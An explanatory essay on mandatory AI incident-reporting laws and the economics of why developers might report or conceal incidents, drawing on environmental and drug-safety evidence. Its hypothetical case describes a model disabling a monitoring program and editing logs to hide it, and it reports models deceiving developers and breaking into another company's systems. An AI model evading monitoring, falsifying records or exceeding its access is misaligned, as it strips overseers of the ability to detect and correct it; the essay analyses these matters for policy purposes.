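# When Burdensome Reporting Rules Push AI Developers Toward Concealment

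## What must AI developers report, and what does a report cost them?

Companies that build the largest AI models must now by law tell governments when those models do serious harm or deceive their developers in certain dangerous ways. They must also publish an account of a model's risks when they release or substantially change it. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's and Illinois's follow in January 2027, and a European code of practice with reporting deadlines has applied since August 2025. The US Congress is considering a federal version.

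Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and they have their own reasons to keep embarrassing failures quiet. Mandatory reporting should narrow that gap. But a report takes work, and it can lead to a fine, a lawsuit, bad press or a delayed product. If staying silent would hurt them less, some companies may not report, and the rule could leave officials knowing less than they should.

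The duties cover two kinds of report. In an incident report, a developer notifies an authority or the public that an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or behaved in a way that reveals a serious risk. For example, a company might write to the state after finding that a model it uses in-house switched off a monitoring program and hid the fact. In a change report, a developer discloses that a model, its safeguards or its permitted uses have changed since the developer last described them. For example, a company might retrain a released model to answer laboratory questions the model used to refuse, and publish new risk tests with the new version.

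### The rules in December 2026

The three state laws are close relatives. Each applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each puts further duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. And the three share a definition of the critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report. It covers four kinds of event:

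- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which in effect are the model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

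"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

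California's SB 53 came first, replacing a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" in its analysis *SB 53* (2025). A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer may amend it later.

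Large developers also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

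A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under § 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2025). The same cap applies to false statements about catastrophic risk and to a developer's failure to follow its own "frontier AI framework", the safety plan that each large developer must write and publish. The penalty provision covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

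New York copied most of this but shortened the deadline. Section 1422 of New York's General Business Law (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The second trigger prevents a company from postponing the deadline by delaying its conclusion. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, counted the 72-hour deadline among the most contentious points of the negotiations. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers reduced these maximums from $10 million and $30 million when they amended the Act, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

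Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Illinois State Association of Counties, *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act also has the 72-hour deadline, and it requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Fines go up to $1 million (Freeman Mathis & Gary, *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*).

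Europe sorts incidents differently, under a code of practice for general-purpose models that accompanies the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. Developers sign the code voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the Act. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code's deadlines are five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Act itself places separate duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those duties depend on what a system does, not on the scale of the model behind it.

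| Rule | Applies from | Deadline for an incident report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
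| EU code of practice | August 2025 | 5 days (serious cybersecurity breach) or 15 days (serious harm) from awareness | AI Office and national authorities |

New York and Illinois have also adopted California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

Developers mostly report changes to the public rather than to a confidential office. In all three states, a developer must publish a "transparency report" on its website before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

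A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a cosponsor, describes a wider reporting duty than the states have. It counts theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents, with no mention of death or injury. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A report 30 days late could then cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as a single violation.

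It has not become law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

### What one report costs

In a hypothetical case, a company has an unreleased model that writes much of its internal software. Over a weekend, the model disables a monitoring program and then edits the log entries that would have shown this. On Monday, an engineer notices that some timestamps are inconsistent.

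The company's filing cost is the staff time, legal review and investigation needed to prepare and send a report. The form is short, and most of the work goes into one line, the reasons the incident qualifies. The company has to determine whether the editing of the logs was "deceptive" or a side effect of a clumsy clean-up routine, whether anyone was running a test that weekend meant to provoke it, and whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk or only a badly configured monitor. Engineers have to reconstruct the weekend before lawyers can answer these questions, and in New York they would have about three days once the facts supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

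As an invented example, suppose five engineers and two lawyers each spend three working days on a report, at $2,000 per person per day. The report would take 21 person-days and cost $42,000. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe reporting under the state laws as "low-cost", though they give no figure. That description seems fair for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, at least for a single incident. A company active in all three states will soon have to report nearly the same facts to three sets of officials under two different deadlines, which adds some work but probably not much. Each state also lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal rule, once officials have designated one.

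Exposure cost is harder to estimate and could be far larger. It covers the penalties, lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity that result from making a report. The penalty clauses in California and New York impose fines for failing to report, making false statements and breaching the developer's published framework, but not for the incident itself. However, an honest report can be evidence of a breach. If a company's framework promises to monitor its in-house models at all times, reporting that they went unmonitored for a weekend comes close to admitting a breach. New York's section on violations contains no safe harbour, meaning a rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who report promptly and honestly.

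The confidentiality rules reduce the legal risk of reporting but don't remove it. New York's oversight office must consider passing incident reports to the state's Attorney General, the official who can sue for penalties. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the Attorney General. New York's Act doesn't let private citizens sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact, so anyone injured by the incident could still go to court. Developers can also face legal demands that don't arise from the reporting laws. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, 15 states demanded the preservation of evidence, according to The Next Web.

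A report can also have a triggered cost, which comes from the further duties it sets off, such as retesting, outside review or a delayed release. The reporting sections of the California and New York laws attach no such duties. The developer's own framework may do so, since it must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents and the company must then follow it. Our invented company's framework might have committed it to suspending the model and repeating its safety tests. If the company had planned a release for the following month, the delay could easily cost more than the investigation and any fine combined.

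The FRONTIER bill would make the possible consequences of reporting more serious. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The case of the weekend with the logs would probably fall well short of that standard. An incident report would not automatically bring an order, but a cautious general counsel would still consider the possibility before filing.

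The cost of reporting an incident includes only what a company would avoid by not reporting it. A responsible company would repair its monitoring and retest the model whether or not it told the state, so that expense doesn't count. New York's annual charge on large developers, which funds the oversight office, doesn't count either. Developers owe it even in years with no incidents, so it gives them no reason to conceal one. Companies would probably bear much of what they call the burden of regulation whether or not they reported incidents.

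### Ways of not reporting

If the state never learns about the weekend's events, they count toward underreporting, which is the share of reportable events that the authority never learns about, whatever the reason. Some reasons are much more blameworthy than others.

Concealment means knowingly withholding or misdescribing something that the developer has reason to think it should report. For example, a company's lawyers conclude that an incident very likely has to be reported, but an executive sends nothing, or sends a note about a "logging fault". Either choice could bring a penalty under the state laws, which penalise large developers for failing to report and for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California also protects employees who tell the authorities, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers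 removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed.

Reclassification is subtler. The company describes the event so that it falls outside the duty, and the deception category has many terms that are open to interpretation. The company might say that the model did not "deceive" anyone because it had no intention to, that a test was running on a neighbouring system, or that the rise in risk was not "material". Any of these claims may be true, and making one is concealment only if the company doesn't believe it. Outsiders will have trouble telling whether it does, and the state laws make an exception for statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

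The European code also has gaps. As The Next Web points out, its reporting deadlines don't apply when a model misbehaves without causing a security breach or measurable harm. A company that doesn't report such a case may therefore be following the rules.

Failure to look happens earlier, when a company avoids the tests or monitoring that would have produced something to report. Arnold and Llerena identify this incentive in duties that depend on risk assessments. If a company must report what an assessment finds, and no rule sets a minimum for the assessment, it gains by assessing less. The quarterly summaries in the state laws look open to this problem, since they cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use. Large developers must describe in the framework how they assess that risk, and they can be penalized for not doing what they described. This is only a partial answer, because they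 write the description themselves.

Some underreporting is accidental. Nobody notices the gap in the logs, or a new engineer mistakes it for a disk error, or the one person who knows about the 72-hour deadline is on holiday. Heavier penalties do little to prevent these mistakes, but a clearer form or better training might help a lot. So a regulator can learn very little from a low number of reports alone about whether companies are hiding things.

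### The claim, and the case against it

The disputed claim is that heavier reporting duties make reporting less honest. A developer that stays quiet avoids the burdens described above unless the event comes to light anyway. If reporting becomes more burdensome and discovery no more likely, silence becomes more attractive. This could happen without any bad intent, for example when a tired manager asks the lawyers for a narrower reading of the rule because the broader one means three weeks of work.

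A heavier reporting duty can make developers report a smaller share of events and still give the government more information. Suppose a narrow duty covers 10 events a year and developers report 9, while a broader, heavier duty covers 100 and they report 50. Developers are less honest under the broader duty, since underreporting rises from a tenth to a half, but the government learns about 41 more events a year. A regulator might reasonably prefer the broader duty. A lower reporting rate is therefore not enough to justify a lighter rule, and a fall in the total number of useful reports would be a stronger argument for one.

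Arnold and Llerena, by contrast, argue that the present duties cover too few incidents and require too little, so the worry about overburdening developers is misplaced. An incident involving stolen weights, loss of control or a materialised catastrophic risk becomes reportable only after somebody has suffered harm, by which time the public will often know about it. Deception is reportable without harm, but only if several contested conditions hold at once, and a developer may be unable to establish them without the investigation that a report should prompt. On their reading, OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report the Hugging Face breach. They conclude that incidents go unreported mainly because nobody has required companies to report them.

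To meet opponents' concerns about SB 53, California lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits, and narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), presents the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, but says California still has to make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

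But Arnold and Llerena accept more of the worry than their headline suggests. They observe that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, which is an exposure cost. They want confidentiality, relaxed deadlines for less urgent events, and a short first notice with the details to follow. They also suggest letting companies pool and anonymise their reports, so that no company suffers for having found a problem. These proposals make sense only if the cost of reporting affects how companies behave.

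The two positions are compatible if the burden of filing a report is separated from the burden of being exposed by it. Filing under current American rules takes little work, since a report requires only four facts and a few days of investigation. The penalties for not reporting are also light, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. But a company that fears prosecutors, plaintiffs and reporters will fear them just as much however short the form is. If developers are hiding incidents under these laws, paperwork seems an unlikely reason.

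Official figures can't yet show how AI developers respond to burdensome reporting rules. California's first summary of the reports it has received is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. All three will anonymise and aggregate the details. For now, most of the evidence on how companies and professionals respond to such rules comes from medicine, aviation, workplaces and pollution control, where mandatory reporting has a much longer history.

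## When is it cheaper to stay silent than to report?

A developer that cares only about money will report an event if reporting costs no more than staying silent. Economists worked out much of the theory of this choice in the 1990s, mostly with polluting firms in mind. A simple version needs four quantities:

- k is the filing cost.
- L is the exposure cost plus the triggered cost, or everything that follows once others know about the event.
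- p is the discovery probability, the chance that the event comes to light even if the developer keeps quiet.
- S is the extra sanction for having concealed it.

A developer that reports pays k + L for certain. A developer that stays silent pays nothing unless somebody finds out, and then it pays both L and S. Its expected cost, the average over many such gambles, is p(L + S). So it reports when

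k + L ≤ p(L + S).

Moving L to the other side gives k ≤ pS − (1 − p)L. The right-hand side is the most a cost-minded developer would spend on paperwork to report. If L is large and p is small, that amount is negative, and the developer wouldn't file even if the form were free.

### A grave incident and a routine change

In a hypothetical severe incident, preparing the report costs a developer $200,000, and the resulting fines, lawsuits, lost customers and delayed release cost $3 million. The developer estimates a 10% chance that the incident will be discovered if it stays silent. Discovery would bring the same $3 million in losses and could add a $1 million fine for hiding the incident, the maximum in California. Reporting therefore costs $3.2 million, while silence has an expected cost of 10% of $4 million, or $400,000.

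A shorter form would not make reporting as cheap as silence. Halving the filing cost lowers the cost of reporting to $3.1 million, and even with no filing cost, reporting would still cost $2.6 million more than silence. To close the gap, the sanction for concealment would have to reach $29 million, or the chance of discovery would have to reach 80%. The daily penalties in the proposed FRONTIER Act could reach $29 million.

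Now suppose a company makes a routine change to a model and owes a change report. The report costs $50,000 to prepare and has no further consequences. The chance that anyone notices a missing report is 2%, and the sanction is again $1 million. The expected cost of not filing is $20,000, so the company saves $30,000 by staying silent. If officials simplify the form until it costs $10,000, the company saves $10,000 by filing.

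| | Severe incident | Routine model change |
|---|---|---|
| Filing cost (k) | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Exposure and triggered cost (L) | $3 million | $0 |
| Discovery probability (p) | 10% | 2% |
| Sanction for concealment (S) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost of reporting | $3.2 million | $50,000 |
| Expected cost of silence | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Reporting becomes as cheap as silence if | S reaches $29 million, or p reaches 80% | k falls to $20,000, or p reaches 5% |

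Paperwork therefore matters mainly for minor reports, while the decision to file a grave one depends more on the consequences of reporting. Those consequences can deter reporting even when they are fairly small. Suppose a developer that stays silent has a 10% chance of being discovered, and would then face a $1 million sanction on top of the same consequences. If filing cost nothing, the developer would report only if the consequences came to less than about $111,000. Above that, simplifying the form would make no difference.

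"Grave" here means grave for the company, which is not always the same as grave for the public. A model might come close to helping someone make a weapon without embarrassing anybody, and a form that takes little effort could be enough to get that incident reported. It would be much harder to get a company to report an incident that harmed few people but implicated a senior executive.

### What a confession should cost

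The standard economic way to encourage self-reporting is to fine people less if they confess. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, imagine an authority that checks each person with probability p and fines the guilty an amount s. People will commit a harmful act only if their gain from it is at least the expected fine, ps. If the authority offers a lower fine, r, to anyone who confesses, a guilty person will confess as long as r is no more than ps.

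If the authority sets r, the fine for confessing, equal to or slightly below ps, the expected fine for staying silent, the guilty all confess. They still pay about ps for the act, so almost nobody who was deterred before commits it now. The authority no longer has to investigate the people who confess, and cautious offenders also gain because they pay a small certain fine instead of risking a large one.

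If the penalty for a concealed violation is s and the chance of discovery is p, the discount for confessing should be s(1 − p), which is largest when the authorities are least likely to find out. At a 10% chance of discovery, someone who confesses should pay a tenth of what they would pay if caught concealing. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small to encourage confession.

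In the severe case above, a silent developer that gets caught pays $4 million, so reporting should cost no more than $400,000, the expected cost of silence. Filing costs $200,000, which leaves $200,000 for consequences that come to $3 million. The state can't close this gap by itself. Suppose $1 million of the consequences are government fines and the rest comes from plaintiffs, customers and the delayed release. If the state waived all the fines for a developer that reports, reporting would still cost $2.2 million, more than five times the expected cost of silence. A safe harbour works best when most of the consequences developers fear come from the government.

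The theory supports reducing the penalty for companies that report their own incidents, but only to about the expected penalty for staying silent. Waiving the penalty entirely would give companies less reason to prevent incidents.

Heavier penalties for the incident itself can discourage reporting. In the inequality, each extra dollar of L adds a full dollar to the cost of reporting but only p dollars to the cost of silence. Livernois and McKenna (1996) modeled this problem in pollution control and showed that, under plausible conditions, lower fines for breaking an emission standard lead more firms to comply with it. Heyes (2000), in the survey *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, describes a version in which a firm's pollution-control machine has come unplugged, and the firm must plug it back in if it reports the problem. If the fine for an unplugged machine is too high, no firm reports,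 and more machines stay unplugged. For firms to report, the penalty for hiding the problem has to exceed the penalty for having it by a wide enough margin.

Prompt reporting also allows damage to be repaired sooner. In Heyes's example, if a coastguard punishes oil spills too harshly, tanker captains may stop reporting them, which delays the clean-up. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) added clean-up to the theory. In its model, firms that report always carry out the clean-up that is worth doing, while silent firms clean up only after the authorities catch them. The government can also threaten silent firms with stiffer penalties at no extra cost, so it needs less enforcement to deter violations.

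This argument applies only partly to AI incidents. A developer can often repair a faulty monitor without telling anyone, so silence doesn't always delay the repair. But if someone has stolen a model's weights, or other companies use the same faulty monitor, people outside the company need to act, and they can't until they know about the problem.

Arun Malik, who independently developed a similar theory, published in 1993, was less sure that self-reporting saves money. In Malik's model, as Heyes summarises it, audits and punishments are both costly, and inspections are unreliable. A regulator that requires self-reports can audit firms less often but has to punish them more often. Whether society gains depends partly on whether auditing or punishing costs more.

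Kaplow and Shavell also point out that processing reports can cost an authority more than it saves on investigations. Suppose that investigating a company costs $100,000, processing a confession and its fine costs $5,000, and the chance of investigation is 2%. On those figures, the report isn't worth requiring. Each confession saves an average of $2,000 in investigation costs but adds $4,900 in processing costs, because the authority would otherwise have processed only the 2% it caught.

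This could be a good argument against filing a report for every small model change, but it covers only a report's value as a substitute for investigation. Officials also want AI reports because they don't yet know what the models do, so a report could be valuable even if it saves no enforcement money.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

The discussion so far has covered companies that already know what happened and only have to decide whether to report it. Often a company has to investigate first, and an investigation creates evidence.

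During a costly environmental review of its Colorado brewery, the Coors Brewing Company learned that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. It disclosed the finding, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. According to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), the state would never have known about the violations if Coors had not looked.

Pfaff and Sanchirico explain why ordinary fines discourage firms from investigating harms they may have caused. A firm must understand a harm before it can repair it, but an investigation leaves behind documents and informed employees, which make the authorities more likely to find out. In their numerical example, the chance of detection is 30% if the firm has investigated and 15% if it has not.

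Suppose the harm would cost $1 million and the fine is $3.33 million. A firm that investigates but repairs nothing expects to pay 30% of the fine, or $1 million, so it will make any repair that costs less than that. A firm that never investigates expects to pay $500,000. If the repair would cost $700,000, the firm does better by not investigating, even though society would gain $300,000 from the repair, minus the cost of investigating.

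In principle, officials could solve this by setting a higher fine, $6.67 million, for firms that hadn't investigated. Both kinds of firm would then expect to pay $1 million. But officials can rarely tell how thoroughly a firm has investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose using evidence that officials do have.

One possibility is to base the fine on how the violation came to light. In the article's example, when officials catch a firm that investigated, they find revealing documents 70% of the time, compared with 20% for a firm that didn't investigate. If officials fined firms one and a third times the harm when they found such documents and eight times the harm when they didn't, the expected fine would equal the harm in both cases. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but with its probabilities, the expected fines equal the harm only at one and a third.) For AI,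 this would mean fining a company less if officials found the violation through its own monitoring logs than if it had kept no logs.

The state could also reduce the fine for firms that disclose. With the same probabilities, it could charge $1 million to a firm that discloses the harm and $6.67 million to any other firm it catches. A firm that investigated would then expect to pay $2 million if it kept quiet, so it would disclose. But Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may disclose only their lesser harms, hoping that inspectors will then leave them alone.

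The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces fines for firms that find and disclose their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that the violations firms disclosed were typically minor, and often failures of reporting. This is consistent with firms hiding worse violations, but it is weak evidence that they did. The policy excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm, so firms had little to gain from using it to disclose those.

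*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers will tend to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep such records. It cites a lawyers' guide to writing company documents that minimise litigation risk, which uses the example of an engineer emailing a supervisor about a possible design flaw. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies and their insurers sometimes prefer to bring in lawyers rather than safety engineers after an incident, and bury the findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and expects the same in AI.

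Duties to test and keep records therefore have to accompany duties to report.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality treats a company as one person with one set of potential losses. In the case of the edited logs, the engineer who noticed the timestamps, the manager responsible for the release and the general counsel would each stand to lose different things. The manager might personally bear many of the consequences of a delay but pay none of the fine. A sanction on the company changes the manager's behaviour only if the company passes it on, for instance through pay or dismissal.

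Legal schemes handle this division poorly. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that schemes for companies that confess often shield the employees involved too, but schemes for employees who confess are rare and treat the employer inconsistently. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) examines cases where several wrongdoers could each confess. If leniency depends on the order in which they report, they race to do so, and the authorities find out sooner.

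An incident is also more likely to be discovered when more people know about it. If seven people know, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is about 13%. With fifty people it is about 64%. This makes a large cover-up risky, but it also gives a company that fears discovery another reason to keep the investigation small.

Some companies report because they think they should. Heyes notes that when economists estimate how reporting responds to enforcement and then set enforcement to zero in their equations, some reporting typically remains. Part of the explanation may be the attitudes of top managers, or employees and customers who won't tolerate dishonesty. Heyes also cites work by Bruno Frey suggesting that coercion can weaken people's willingness to do the right thing voluntarily. For companies like these, the filing cost mostly determines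 how much they spend to be honest, an expense that companies avoid by concealing.

A report can also benefit the company that files it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better for risks that those reporting share an interest in monitoring. A developer whose systems have been attacked might gladly report the method if it expects to hear about attacks on its competitors.

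The probability of discovery is the hardest quantity to estimate. Past cases are little help because the record omits those that never came out. Even developers see only part of what their models do. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two incidents the company reported, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. A developer also has to guess whether officials who learned of an event could prove that it was reportable. If they have a 50% chance of proving it, the expected sanction for concealment is half what it would be if proof were certain.

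This uncertainty matters little in the severe incident above, where silence is cheaper at any discovery probability below 80%, so a developer would stay silent whether it guessed 5% or 50%. It matters more for the routine change, where the threshold is 5% and a small error could reverse the decision. Companies also know more about their own secrets than regulators do. Kaplow and Shavell observe that some people stay silent because they know their act is unlikely to come out, and a discount based on the average chance of discovery won't persuade them.

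Companies can also lower their chance of being discovered. Heyes describes factories that could set up clean dummy areas for inspectors to sample, or buy surrounding land to keep inspectors' sensors at a distance. Heavier penalties make such efforts more worthwhile. In the severe case, cutting the chance of discovery from 10% to 5% saves a silent developer $200,000 when the sanction is $1 million, but $1.6 million when it is $29 million. The larger sanction, which should have made reporting worthwhile, could therefore lead the developer to spend more on hiding instead.

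Similarly, in Nowell and Shogren's model of illegal waste dumping, also in Heyes's survey, raising the fine may increase dumping if firms can contest enforcement, but making legal disposal cheaper reliably reduces it. This is a reason to make reporting less burdensome before raising the penalty for silence.

Finally, developers and regulators deal with each other repeatedly. Heyes reports that in Connecticut, officials knew of about 800 pollution violations in an average year, penalised only 21 and charged an average of $221. American firms mostly complied with pollution rules despite such weak penalties, although the simple theory predicts that they would ignore the rules. Winston Harrington suggested in 1988 that regulators could achieve this compliance by forgiving firms with good records and treating firms with bad ones harshly, which would give firms a reason to keep a good record.

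Something similar may happen with self-reports. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that had reported their own violations. Such goodwill can be a powerful incentive because a company is certain to get it by reporting, but pays the penalty for concealment only if it is caught. In the severe case, goodwill worth $2.8 million would encourage reporting as much as an extra $28 million in sanctions. Only a few companies count as large frontier developers, and they will deal with the same state offices for years, so a reputation for candour could be valuable to them.

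But lenient treatment can also weaken prevention. Stafford's *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (2008) found in a theoretical model that the promise of gentler enforcement leads firms to look for, fix and disclose more of their accidental violations. Under reasonable conditions, it can also lead them to put less effort into complying and rely instead on finding and disclosing violations afterwards.

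## Does paperwork reduce the reporting of drug and device harms?

Regulators usually approve a new drug after trials in a few hundred to a few thousand patients, too few to reveal every side effect. They learn about many of the others only if doctors, pharmacists, patients or manufacturers report them once the drug is on sale. A clinician who reports a side effect usually risks little but loses some time, so drug safety is a good place to look for the effect of paperwork by itself.

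### How a report reaches the regulator

In Switzerland, a doctor who suspects a side effect fills in an online form with at least some details of the patient, the drug, the reaction and the person reporting. The form goes to Swissmedic, the national medicines agency, whose staff assess the case and compare it with others. Doctors can also tell the manufacturer, which must itself pass on safety information.

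Swiss law requires health professionals to report drug reactions that are serious or previously unknown. Many other countries leave the choice to the clinician, as Suleiman (2025) notes in *Improving ADR reporting in Jordan*. In Britain the public can report too. Guidance from the medicines regulator, MHRA's *Insulin pumps and continuous glucose monitoring (CGM) equipment*, explains to patients and their families how to use its Yellow Card scheme.

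American rules for medical devices put most of the reporting duty on companies. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death, serious injury or malfunction, and five working days when the public needs urgent protection from substantial harm. Importers and some health facilities must also report, while clinicians and patients may do so voluntarily, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of all device reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025).

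### How many side effects go unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for side effects and then worked out how many had reached a reporting system. The median rate of underreporting was 94%. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, it was still 85%.

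Later estimates are no better. According to *Secondary use of electronic health record data* (Linder et al., 2010), American physicians report fewer than 1% of adverse drug events to the FDA. Swiss clinicians have a legal duty to report, but earlier studies cited in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* (Weber, Bartel et al., 2026) found that they reported only 3% to 12% of hospital admissions caused by side effects.

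But reporting rates vary widely, even for dangerous reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* compares two studies of severe skin reactions. Canada's monitoring programme received reports on only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Staff at a single Australian centre reported 71.6% of 81 cases. Busy clinicians can evidently report most serious cases under some conditions.

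### What clinicians blame

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2016) surveyed 1,001 pharmacists in South Korea for *Predictive Factors of Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions among Community Pharmacists*. About 87% had come across a side effect, but only 29% had ever reported one. Of the 898 included in the analysis of obstacles, more than 70% agreed that pharmacists don't report because a reaction is already well known, isn't serious, or may not have come from the drug. These reasons are mostly judgements about whether a report is worth sending, though a pharmacist who thinks a report is barely worth sending might still send it if it took only a minute.

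Pharmacists who had reported were less likely to complain about paperwork than those who hadn't. Their odds of calling the procedure too complex were about a third as high, their odds of not knowing how to report were about a fifth as high, and their odds of worrying about the pharmacy's liability were two-fifths as high. Lack of time and lack of pay bothered both groups about equally.

The survey can't show whether pharmacists reported because they found the form simple. Those who had filed a report may have found it simple because filing one taught them that the procedure was manageable.

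For *Why Clinicians Don't Report Adverse Drug Events* (2018), Hohl, Small and colleagues questioned pharmacists and physicians in British Columbia and observed them at work for 238 hours. In that time, the clinicians investigated 65 suspected drug harms. They recorded 41 in patients' charts but reported none to an outside agency. The external forms typically had around 35 fields and asked for information already in the chart. "The more fields, the less likely I am to enter it," one pharmacist told the researchers.

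The forms were also poorly suited to the work. In 45 of the 65 cases, the clinician couldn't confirm the diagnosis before the end of the shift, and the reporting systems didn't let anyone update or withdraw a report later. One patient who had been taking the painkiller naproxen arrived vomiting blood. Doctors found a stomach ulcer and blamed the drug, but a biopsy several weeks later revealed cancer, so a prompt report would have given the regulator the wrong diagnosis.

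None of the 65 events came from an error in ordering, dispensing or giving a drug, so fear of blame is unlikely to explain why nobody reported them. The burden of reporting is therefore a strong candidate, but with no reports, Hohl and colleagues could not compare people who reported with people who didn't.

The newest of these surveys, *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists* (Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler, 2026), covers 1,108 Swiss physicians and pharmacists. Time was the leading barrier to reporting, and 43% thought reporting took too long. A standard report takes at least about 10 minutes, but the median respondent would spend at most 10 minutes on one, and 35% would spend no more than five.

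Even so, Strobel and colleagues conclude that lack of information matters more than lack of time. About 41% of the physicians were unfamiliar with the reporting system, and 55% of all respondents wanted clearer guidance on what to report. In addition, 24% had legal concerns. Of those who answered a question about side effects caused by a medication error, 22% said they would report only anonymously, and 12% said they wouldn't report at all. Only about 2% of Swiss physicians and 3% of pharmacists took part, and people who care about drug safety were probably more likely to respond.

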